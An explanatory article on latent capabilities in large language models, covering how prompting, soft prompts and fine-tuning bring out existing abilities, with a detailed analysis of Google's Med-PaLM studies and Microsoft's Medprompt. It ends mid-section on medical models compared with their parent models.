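# Latent capabilities revealed by fine-tuning large language models for specific applications

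## What it means for a language model to have a latent capability

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible continuation is. A latent capability is an ability that such a model does not show under ordinary testing but does show after a change too small to have taught it. The change might be a rewording of the question, a few solved examples added before it, or brief further training. Improvements after such changes are common, but their cause is often unclear. The model may already have had the ability, the training may have taught it, or the first test may have marked good answers wrong.

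Whether a skill is latent or absent matters a good deal to people who test models for dangerous skills. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent skill. Installing an absent skill takes more of both, and the amount needed is easier to predict. Recording only that a model failed a test does not distinguish the two cases.

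### From predicting text to doing a task

Developers start by training a base model, which learns only to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%. The procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss.

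A language model needs more than grammar to predict text well. It can assign a high probability to the right token after "23 + 34 =", and after thousands of other sums, only if its parameters encode something that works like addition. It learns medical facts in the same way, because its training text contains many sentences that only someone who knew those facts could complete. But training also favours whatever usually comes next, and the text after an exam question on a web page may well be another exam question rather than an answer.

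Suppose a base model receives the line "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?" and continues with "Which vitamin deficiency causes rickets?", which an examiner would mark wrong. If the words "Answer: vitamin" are added after the original question, the same model, with the same parameters, writes "C".

Real base models behave much like this. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observed them repeating the question, inventing further questions, adding background, or answering in a form people find unhelpful. Jan Leike of OpenAI gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if filling out a random web page.

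Lin and colleagues also measured how much a base model differs from its tuned version. They had a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests and, at every position, checked how the base version ranked the token the chat version had chosen. That token was the base version's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The disagreements clustered on stylistic words such as "Thank" and "However", while the two versions agreed on most of the words that carried the information. This is good evidence that the facts were already in the base model, though the method makes the base model look somewhat better than it is, because at each position it was given everything the chat version had written so far, including the opening words that set the direction of the answer.

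### Ways of changing what a model does

The lightest methods change only the model's input. In few-shot prompting, the user puts worked examples before the question; a test with no examples is called "zero-shot". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the model's context window. The gain can be small. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, GPT-3 scored 81.5 points with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. Its developers left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one it saw in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, quotes this caution.

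Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In the standard demonstration, reproduced in the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans. The worked example goes through the count ("Roger started with 5 balls"), while an ordinary example would give only the total. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues gave eight such examples to PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. It got the highest score reported at the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ahead of a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for the task.

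Self-consistency means sampling several answers from the model and taking the most common one. If 40% of the samples are right and the wrong answers vary widely, the most common answer will nearly always be right, so the score can more than double without any change to the model.

Every token enters a language model as a list of numbers. A soft prompt adds a few extra lists before the input, which correspond to no actual words, and training adjusts them while the model itself stays frozen. In a model that uses 2,048 numbers per token, a soft prompt of five tokens has 10,240 trainable numbers. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) found that this works as well as retraining the whole model once models pass a few billion parameters. Google used a version of the method for its medical model Med-PaLM. The guide *Scaling Down to Scale Up*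 (2023) reports that five soft tokens worked as well as 150 in an 11-billion-parameter model, as one would expect if the soft prompt mostly directs the model towards a capability it already has.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, freezes the original parameters and adds a correction to some of the model's tables of numbers. Each correction is the product of two thin tables. A 4,096-by-4,096 table has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 correction to it needs only 65,536 trainable numbers.

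Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, in the hope that the model will follow instructions it has never seen. It is often the first stage of a longer process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. It then had people rank the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, in which the model wrote responses and training made the ones with high reward more probable. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, the check can replace the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

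Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the starting model, and the mathematics of that penalty bears directly on what counts as latent. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the ideal result of such training as

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

where p₀ is the starting model's probability of response y to prompt x, q is the probability after training, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies what was there before. Take a right response that starts at 1% with a reward of 1, against a wrong one at 99% with a reward of 0. With β at 0.5 the right response climbs to about 7%; with β at 0.1 it passes 99%. A rare behaviour can thus become the normal one quite abruptly, although the starting model could already produce it. A response that starts at exactly zero stays there.

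### Performance, capability and the size of the change

A score measures performance, which is what the model did under one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish performance from competence with the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but gets them wrong in bad light. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some choice of prompt, sampling method and so on, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model is "trying" to add when adding is the best explanation of its output; the word doesn't imply that the model has a will. To test for this, they vary the question "What is 23 + 34?". The answer should change if 23 is replaced with 24, but not if the question is reworded to ask for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will get the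 original sum right but fail the test, because its answer never changes.

By this standard, the scurvy failure is very weak evidence of what the base model can do, since it was not attempting an answer. Harding and Sharadin suggest that few-shot examples get the model to attempt the right task, while chain-of-thought prompting makes its attempts succeed more often. They admit that one case is awkward for their account. If training stopped a model from ever attempting hate speech, whatever the prompt, most people would want to say that the ability was gone, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

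Fine-tuning is harder to fit into a definition of latent capability because it changes the parameters and so, strictly, produces a different model. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training one. They treat success after a very small amount of tuning, relative to the original training, as indirect evidence that the ability was already there. The amount matters because a network with random parameters will learn French if it trains on enough French, and nobody would say that the random network had latent French. Any claim that tuning brought out an ability therefore has to state how many examples, how many trainable parameters and how much computation the tuning used.

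OpenAI suggested in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the procedure used to train InstructGPT "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. This is weak evidence on its own, since 2% of 300 billion tokens is six billion, enough to contain a great many new facts. Ouyang and colleagues have better evidence. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such requests were very rare in its tuning data, and GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting. The tuning examples are therefore very unlikely to have taught InstructGPT these abilities.

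*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a sharp distinction, in which a capability is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal numbers while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. This rule is easy to apply, but some cases fit it poorly. A soft prompt requires training but leaves the model itself unchanged, so it is unclear which side of the line it falls on. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully tuned one. The rule would count the recovered capability as absent before training, although so few parameters seem unlikely to hold a new skill.

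Li and Liu accept that whether a model has a latent capability is a matter of degree. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of text, so "can produce the answer" is true in nearly every case and useless as a criterion. They ask instead what the model can produce within a finite budget, which they hold always depends on the base model, the sampling method, the marking method and the computation available. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly uses two thresholds, with success practically impossible below the lower one and reliable above the higher one. Many disputed cases lie in between. If a correct answer turns up once in a hundred samples, whether it is within reach depends on whether the user can draw and check a thousand samples or gets only one try.

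### Three explanations of a gain

Suppose the base model from the scurvy example scores 10% on a medical exam and 70% after fine-tuning. One possible explanation is elicitation, meaning that the model already contained the facts and fine-tuning made it answer questions instead of continuing them. This may take very little training. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" has several fitting replies, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2", and that one example can show which kind of reply the task calls for. If eight interpretations are equally likely, identifying the right one takes three bits of information, regardless of how much knowledge the model then needs to answer.

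Fine-tuning may instead have taught the model the medical facts. The score before tuning can't rule this out because, as Donoway and colleagues stress, a model with a latent ability and a model without it can have the same zero-shot score. The two cases should differ in how the gain depends on the training data. If the examples only showed the model how to answer, it should also improve on diseases that none of them mentioned. If they supplied the facts, the improvement should stay close to the material they covered and should require many more examples. Donoway and colleagues propose excess description length (EDL) as a measure, in bits, of how much generalizable information the model takes from the data.

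The scoring may also have hidden an ability the untuned model already had. For example, the model may have written "a lack of ascorbic acid", which is correct, when the marking program accepted only "vitamin C". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and faulty reading of answers among the reasons a single failed item doesn't prove that a capability is missing. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates, but the drop came from how the test handled a superficial change in the code's formatting. Where the old outputs survive, researchers can easily mark them again with a better rule and see how much of the gain remains.

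A single gain can have more than one of these causes. Donoway and colleagues work through a simplified case in which a model quickly learns the required form of answer, then slowly learns the skill itself, so the early part of the curve provides little information about the skill. They recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

The type of training doesn't determine whether an ability was latent or new. Li and Liu argue that fine-tuning on demonstrations can add new abilities, since the demonstrations may come from a stronger model and contain things the student could never have produced, while reinforcement learning under a heavy penalty may only make existing behaviour more frequent. Others expect elicitation to explain most of what is observed. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) summarises recent work as showing that base models already have strong abilities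 and that later training adds little, and cites the token comparison by Lin and colleagues. However, that comparison concerned tuning for the manner of a helpful assistant, so it isn't evidence about tuning on new facts or harder mathematics.

### Latent and emergent abilities

People often confuse "latent" with "emergent". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Emergence is therefore a comparison between models of different sizes tested by the same method, whereas latency concerns a single model under different methods.

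An ability can look emergent and also be latent in smaller models. If a small model fails with a plain prompt and a large one succeeds, the ability looks emergent. If tuning on a few examples then improves the small model's performance too, the ability was already latent there, but the plain prompt did not bring it out. Wei and colleagues mention a similar case. In one study, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at around 100 billion, which suggested that only very large models could follow new instructions. Shortly afterwards, another group got the same behaviour by fine-tuning much smaller models of a different design.

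## The Med-PaLM study of medical question answering

In December 2022, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google published *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, a study of language models answering medical questions. They varied the model's size, tuning and prompt, so readers can estimate what each contributed. In their tests, Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose model, scored 67.6% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, more than 17 points above the previous record. Med-PaLM, made from Flan-PaLM with only 40 training examples, wrote answers to patients' questions that came close to clinicians' answers on several measures.

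Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on the exam before any medical tuning, so the 40 examples did not produce that score. Google has since replaced these models with Med-PaLM 2, which Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*.

### The questions and the models

The researchers combined seven sets of questions into a benchmark called MultiMedQA. Four are multiple choice. MedQA has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US licensing exam, most of which describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, a drug or the next step in treatment. MedMCQA draws on Indian medical entrance exams, and its questions are often shorter, such as asking which of four drugs raises the hormone prolactin the most. PubMedQA gives the abstract of a research paper without its conclusion and asks whether the answer to the paper's question is yes, no or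 maybe. The fourth set takes questions on six subjects, including anatomy and medical genetics, from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many topics.

The other three sets require written answers. LiveQA contains questions that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and MedicationQA contains consumers' questions about drugs. Singhal and colleagues compiled the last set, HealthSearchQA, from 3,375 common internet searches, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?"

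Google trained the base model, PaLM, on 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, computer code and social media conversations. PaLM came in three sizes (8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters), and each was trained on the text once. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning. According to *The Flan Collection* (2023), the tuning mixture contained 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples. The mixture was meant to make the model follow instructions of all kinds.

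### Where the exam score came from

Singhal and colleagues gave PaLM and Flan-PaLM the same few-shot prompts, with five worked examples for MedQA and MedMCQA and three for PubMedQA, where the abstracts take up more room. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model and number of parameters | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion | 25.7 | 26.7 | 34.0 |
| Flan-PaLM, 8 billion | 35.4 | 34.5 | 67.6 |
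| PaLM, 62 billion | 40.9 | 43.4 | 57.8 |
| Flan-PaLM, 62 billion | 46.1 | 46.2 | 77.2 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 58.9 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion | 60.3 | 56.5 | 79.0 |

MedQA questions had four options in this test, so guessing gets about 25%. The smallest PaLM was therefore doing no better than chance, while the largest got 58.9%. A simple correction for guessing makes the scores easier to compare. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its score will be

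k + (1 − k)/4

By this estimate, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM had learned roughly 1% of the answers and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM roughly 45%. Instruction tuning raised the larger model's figure only to 47%.

The large PaLM had also already beaten the previous record of 50.3%, held by PubMedGPT, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers. PaLM scored more than eight points higher with five examples in its prompt and no tuning.

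Chain-of-thought prompting did not change Flan-PaLM's score on MedQA, which was 60.3% with or without it, and its score on MedMCQA fell from 56.5% to 53.6%. Singhal and colleagues had written the reasoning in the worked examples with help from clinicians. In most of the MedQA examples, the reasoning began with a line about referring to Wikipedia articles for help, although the model could not look anything up.

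Self-consistency, a vote among 11 chain-of-thought answers to each question, did raise the MedQA score, from 60.3% to 67.6%, or about 93 more correct answers. The researchers ran the test four times and found very little variation, so chance in sampling can't explain the improvement. The gain on MedMCQA was only 1.1 points. Voting beat the ordinary few-shot prompt in five of the six MMLU subjects, with the largest gain, 6.7 points, in anatomy.

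The final MedQA score is 41.9 points higher than the smallest PaLM's. In the order above, size added 33.2 points, instruction tuning 1.4 and voting 7.3. The split depends partly on the order because instruction tuning helped the small model much more than the large one. If tuning comes first, it adds 9.7 points and size adds 24.9, which is still the largest share.

The 8-billion and 540-billion-parameter models are separate models trained on the same text, and the larger one learned far more medicine from it. The difference between them is therefore not a case of eliciting latent ability. Nothing in the comparison suggests that the small model had the missing knowledge and failed to show it.

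At the smallest size, tuning added 9.7 points and lifted the model from chance to clearly above it, as one would expect if the small PaLM knew some medicine but could not use it in response to the prompt. But tuning on 15 million examples could also have taught the model new medicine, since some of the tasks may have contained relevant facts. The figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Tuning added little at 540 billion parameters, where five examples in the prompt seem to have been enough to show the model what an exam answer looks like. It also added two points or less in five of the six MMLU subjects. The exception was professional medicine, where the score rose from 75.0% to 83.8%.

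Voting is the clearest case of elicitation in the exam results. It changes no parameters and adds no medical facts, so the right answers must already have been among the model's outputs. However, voting only makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, so if that answer is wrong, a vote over 11 samples will usually still select it.

Singhal and colleagues also drew 41 samples per question and used the agreement among them as a measure of confidence. When they withheld the 45% of answers with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%. Agreement among the samples therefore indicated which answers were more reliable, information that a single answer without a measure of confidence does not provide.

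In one of the published answers, Flan-PaLM was asked which antiviral drug had relieved a 65-year-old man's stiffness, tremor and shuffling walk. It identified Parkinson's disease and ruled out one of the options, the familiar treatment levodopa, because levodopa is not an antiviral. It chose amantadine, an antiviral that also treats Parkinson's. None of the worked examples in the published chain-of-thought prompt for MedQA concerned Parkinson's disease or antiviral drugs, so the facts must have come from the model's parameters.

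PaLM's training text might also have included some of the exam questions with their answers. Singhal and colleagues respond that, in Google's earlier work on PaLM, the gap between the 8-billion and 540-billion-parameter models was similar whether or not the test data had appeared in the training text. This makes memorisation unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the comparison did not cover these medical exams. Memorised answers would also be latent in the base model, though they would be evidence of a much narrower ability than knowing medicine.

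### The jump on PubMedQA

PubMedQA looks like the opposite case. Instruction tuning raised the largest model's score from 55.0% to 79.0% and the smallest model's from 34.0% to 67.6%. Voting, which had helped on MedQA, lowered the largest model's score to 75.2%.

The test also measures reading more than memory, because the evidence for each answer is in the abstract. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, examined 200 of the questions and found that 96.5% required reasoning about quantities, most often a comparison between two groups of patients. For example, one question is whether giving patients statins before heart bypass surgery reduces a type of irregular heartbeat. The correct answer is yes, because in the abstract 16% of the patients on statins developed it, against 33% of the others. A person working alone got 78.0% of such questions right, so Flan-PaLM was already at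 about the human level.

PaLM's low scores may be a poor measure of its ability to read. Of the 1,000 questions that Jin and colleagues labelled by hand, 55.2% had the answer yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe. If the 500 test questions have the same proportions, a program that always answers yes will get 276 right, and one that always answers no will get 169. The largest PaLM got 275 right and the smallest got 170.

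The prompt may have contributed to this, because all three of its worked examples have the answer no. A small model could easily copy that pattern and score close to 34%. The largest model would have had to ignore the pattern and answer yes nearly every time, perhaps because papers with a question for a title usually find that the answer is yes. The scores fit this explanation, but a model that gave a mixture of answers could also score 55%. Counting how often each model answered yes, no and maybe would settle the question, as would a second run with one example of each answer.

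If PaLM was giving the same answer almost every time, it was not really doing the task, much like the base model that responds to an exam question with another exam question. The tuning would then have made its answers depend on the abstract, which they previously did not. This is a stronger claim than saying that the tuning fixed the format, since "yes" was already an acceptable answer.

Another possible explanation is that the tuning mixture contained PubMedQA questions. *SMART* (2024), a study of how to choose data for instruction tuning, lists 128 representative tasks from the mixture. Many have numbered names in the style of *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), an earlier collection of 1,616 tasks. One task with such a name and format is *task846 pubmedqa classification*, a data set on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. Each example gives a question from PubMedQA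 and the paper's conclusion, and the model must answer yes or no. None of the tasks that *Super-NaturalInstructions* reserved for testing is based on PubMedQA, so a developer who reused the training tasks would probably have included this one.

The matching names make it plausible that Flan-PaLM trained on task 846, but they don't prove it. The task is also easier than PubMedQA because it shows the model the conclusion, which the model only has to turn into a yes or a no. PubMedQA withholds the conclusion, so the model has to work from the results. Training on task 846 would still have taught Flan-PaLM to base its answer on the passage. It could have undermined the test more if the task and PubMedQA shared questions, because Flan-PaLM would then have seen the conclusions that the test was supposed to hide.

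The 24-point gain therefore has at least two plausible explanations, and the published scores can't show how much each contributed. Neither involves new medical knowledge. Tuning the same model in the same way added 1.4 points on MedQA, where knowledge matters most.

### How Google made Med-PaLM

Flan-PaLM scored well on medical exams but did not answer patients' questions well. Clinicians found many of its written answers incomplete and some potentially harmful, even when the prompt included worked examples. Singhal and colleagues responded by developing a method they called instruction prompt tuning.

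The researchers first drew questions at random from HealthSearchQA, LiveQA and MedicationQA. Five clinicians in the United States and Britain wrote model answers, then discarded any question they felt they could not answer ideally, for instance because the necessary information was not known. This left 40 examples.

Next, the researchers created a soft prompt of 100 artificial tokens. Each token consisted of 18,432 trainable numbers, for a total of 1,843,200, equal to about 0.0003% of the model's parameter count. These numbers all started at random values between −0.5 and 0.5.

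The input began with the soft prompt, which was the same for every set of questions. It was followed by a written prompt for the particular set, with instructions, worked examples or both, and then the patient's question. In earlier prompt tuning, the soft prompt usually replaced the written one. With both, the soft prompt could capture what the medical tasks had in common while the written prompt gave the details of each.

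Training adjusted only the soft prompt, to make the clinicians' answers more probable. It ran for 200 steps of 32 examples each, so each of the 40 examples came up about 160 times. The researchers tried several training settings, and a clinician ranked the resulting models' answers to other questions. They named the version the clinician preferred Med-PaLM.

Forty answers cannot contain much medical knowledge. At 100 words each, they would total 4,000 words, roughly the length of a magazine article, and repeating them 160 times adds no facts. The soft prompt is large enough to store all 40 answers, but they could supply facts about only a few dozen topics, and the later evaluation used 140 other questions. Any knowledge of topics the answers did not cover had to come from Flan-PaLM.

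Forty answers can show very well what kind of answer a clinician would give, including how long it should be, how many possible causes to list and when to send the patient to a doctor. The first three sample Med-PaLM answers in the study, on ear pain, night sweats and hepatitis A, all advise readers with worrying or persistent symptoms to see a doctor.

Singhal and colleagues also tried the method on the exams, training a separate soft prompt on exam questions with examples written by five clinicians. Using this prompt with chain-of-thought prompting and voting, Flan-PaLM scored 67.2% on MedQA, against 67.6% without a soft prompt. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but the result is consistent with the idea that a soft prompt can direct the model's behaviour but cannot add much knowledge. The exam format left little to improve, since the model could already answer by picking a letter.

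### What the clinicians found

To compare the written answers, Singhal and colleagues selected 140 questions, 100 from HealthSearchQA and 20 each from LiveQA and MedicationQA. A group of clinicians and the 540-billion-parameter versions of Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM each answered every question. Nine other clinicians, in the United States, Britain and India, then rated the answers without knowing where they came from. Only one clinician rated each answer. Five people in India with no medical training separately judged how helpful the answers were.

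The main results, as percentages of answers, were:

| Rating | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| Contains some correct recall of knowledge | 76.3 | 95.4 | 97.8 |
| Contains some incorrect recall of knowledge | 23.1 | 16.9 | 3.6 |
| Leaves out important information | 47.2 | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
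| Could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Helpful, according to the lay raters | 60.6 | 80.3 | 91.1 |

The preprint gives Med-PaLM's agreement with consensus as 92.6% in its summary and detailed results, but as 92.9% in one passage of the main text. The 92.9% is probably a mistake, because it is also the clinicians' score.

The largest changes are much too big to be due to chance. Out of 140 answers, Med-PaLM had 43 more than Flan-PaLM that agreed with consensus, and about 45 fewer that were missing information. It had only three or four more with incorrect content. Singhal and colleagues found this increase surprising, but with so few questions, chance could easily have produced a decrease instead. The safer reading is that Med-PaLM was no better than Flan-PaLM on this measure and far worse than the clinicians. About one in ten of Med-PaLM's answers had an error that the raters thought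 had great clinical significance, compared with none of the clinicians' answers.

Each answer had only one rater, which adds some uncertainty. Clinicians may disagree about whether an omission is serious, and with one rating per answer there is no way to measure how often they did. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that ratings of harm are subjective. Hiding the source of the answers helped, but raters could still have guessed it in some cases if the three sets differed noticeably in length or style.

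Length may explain much of the improvement. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuning taught Med-PaLM to write more detailed answers, which would leave out less but have more room for mistakes. The wording of the ratings makes length a bigger problem, because raters judged correct recall by whether an answer contained any evidence of it, such as one relevant fact. If each sentence independently has a 50% chance of including such a fact, a one-sentence answer will pass half the time and a four-sentence answer 94% of the time, even if the model knows no more.

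For example, when asked whether stress causes nosebleeds, a physician replied in two sentences that it can, because stress often raises blood pressure. Med-PaLM's eight-sentence reply covered blood pressure, blood vessels in the nose and clotting, made the point about clotting twice in a row, and recommended seeing a doctor about frequent nosebleeds. Singhal and colleagues include this among the cases where the physician's answer counted as incomplete. Med-PaLM's answer was fuller, though much of the extra length was repetition.

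But length can't explain all of the improvement. A longer answer has more chances to include a false statement, yet the share of answers with incorrect recall fell from 23.1% to 16.9%. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, but if the answers did get longer, even an unchanged share would mean fewer errors per sentence. Length alone also doesn't easily explain why the share of potentially harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 5.9%. Some of that fall may reflect the advice to see a doctor, which makes almost any answer safer and which a model can learn to give from a few examples. The rest suggests that Med-PaLM made better use of knowledge already in Flan-PaLM.

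The lay raters' judgements support the same conclusion. They thought 90.8% of Flan-PaLM's answers addressed the question, but only 60.6% were helpful. Clinicians saw evidence that Flan-PaLM had understood the question in 90.5% of cases. Its answers were mostly on the right subject but didn't offer enough, and a model that has the knowledge can learn to offer more from a few dozen examples.

Flan-PaLM's answers may have been so thin partly because of its instruction tuning. Many of the tasks in collections like *Super-NaturalInstructions* have answers of a single word or digit, such as a 1 or a 0 for whether one sentence follows from another, or "cause" or "effect" for how two events are related. Training on millions of such examples may well make a model terse. The written prompts may also have encouraged short answers. One of those published with the study contains six sample answers to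 patients' questions, five of which are no more than three sentences long.

If so, Med-PaLM's gain came partly from restoring something that earlier tuning had suppressed, and the base model might have done better than 61.9% with a suitable prompt. Singhal and colleagues did not include PaLM in the human evaluation, so there is no rating to compare. They also did not train a soft prompt on 40 long, careful answers about another subject, such as law or car repair. If that had improved the medical answers by nearly as much, the improvement would have come from how the examples were written, and the model would have supplied all the medical knowledge.

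## Specialised models compared with the general models they came from

If tuning a model for medicine reveals or adds medical ability, the tuned model should beat the general model it came from when both get equally good prompts. The Med-PaLM study did not settle this for written answers. Later studies compared medical models directly with the models they were tuned from, some of which were base models and some of which had already been instruction-tuned.

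### Med-PaLM 2 and its better starting point

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023, three months after the first version. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) changed the base model to PaLM 2 and changed the tuning and prompts at the same time. The tuning changed the model's own parameters, whereas Med-PaLM's had adjusted only a soft prompt. The training data consisted of 193,000 exam questions (10,178 from MedQA and 182,822 from MedMCQA) and 64 written answers to patients' questions. The 64 answers made up a quarter of the training mixture, so each one appeared about 1,900 times as often as a question from MedMCQA.

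With a few worked examples in the prompt, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | 60.3 | 56.5 | 79.0 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 79.7 | 71.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4 | 81.4 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4-base | 86.1 | 73.7 | 80.4 |

Med-PaLM 2 beat Flan-PaLM by 19.4 points on MedQA with the same examples. Some of that gain came from the better base model and some from the medical tuning, but the main results include no score for PaLM 2 without the tuning, so how much each contributed is unknown.

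The GPT-4 scores suggest that the base model mattered more than medical tuning. GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to be an assistant, had no special medical tuning, yet it scored 6.4 points higher than Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA. Med-PaLM 2 also scored about a point below GPT-4 on MedMCQA, even though it had trained on 182,822 questions from the same source. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are different models and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data.

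A prompting method called ensemble refinement raised Med-PaLM 2's MedQA score from 79.7% to 85.4%, while taking the most common of 11 answers reached 83.7%. In ensemble refinement, the model first wrote 11 answers with reasoning, then read all 11 and wrote an improved answer. It repeated the second step 33 times, and the most common result became the final answer. Med-PaLM 2's best-known score, 86.5%, comes from a separate version that Google tuned only on exam questions.

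On 1,066 questions from patients, physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine measures. The physicians' answers did better on the ninth, inaccurate or irrelevant content. Length again makes the result hard to interpret. On the 140 questions from the earlier study, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 794 characters long, against about 566 for Med-PaLM and 338 for physicians.

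### Medprompt: a general model with better prompts

In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that GPT-4 outperformed Med-PaLM 2 without any tuning when they used a prompting method they called Medprompt.

The method starts with an exam's training questions, whose correct answers are known. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for each one. If the answer is wrong, the program discards the question, because the reasoning is probably wrong too. The program converts each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings.

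For each test question, the program finds the five stored questions with the closest embeddings and puts them in the prompt as worked examples, with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer. Shuffling helps because GPT-4 tends to favour options in certain positions, whatever their content.

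On MedQA, writing out the reasoning added 3.4 points, and the worked examples and the shuffled vote added 2.2 each. Nori and colleagues added the parts one at a time and warn that a different order would have given different figures. The complete method scored 90.2%, compared with Med-PaLM 2's best of 86.5%. It equalled or beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine multiple-choice tests in MultiMedQA. It used five calls to the model per question, compared with 44 for ensemble refinement.

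Medical experts did not have to write the worked examples. GPT-4 scored 86.9% on MedQA with reasoning it had written itself, and 83.8% with the reasoning clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2's prompts. The researchers kept a fifth of each test hidden until they had finished designing the method. GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest (91.3% against 90.6%), so they had probably not fitted the prompts to the test. GPT-4 may still have seen some of the questions during its original training, which this check can't detect.

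Most of Medprompt's gain looks like elicitation, since GPT-4's parameters never changed and it wrote the reasoning itself. But Medprompt stores thousands of exam questions with known answers, and one about the same disease could supply a fact that GPT-4 lacked. Fine-tuning would use much the same material.

Nothing in Medprompt is specific to medicine. On eight other tests, including law, accounting, electrical engineering and nursing, it beat a plain prompt by 7.3 points on average, close to its 7.1-point gain on the medical tests. No specialised models were run on those eight tests, so the results don't show whether tuning would have done better than prompting. The medical results don't show that medical tuning was useless either, because Med-PaLM 2, which scored lower, came from a different base model and was tested without Medprompt.

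### Medical models against their own parents

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they came from. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), covered ten medical language models and added questions about hospital notes. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Most of their developers had taken a general model, such as Meta's Llama 2, and trained it further on medical text, mainly research papers from the PubMed database. Some had added exam questions or conversations to the training material.

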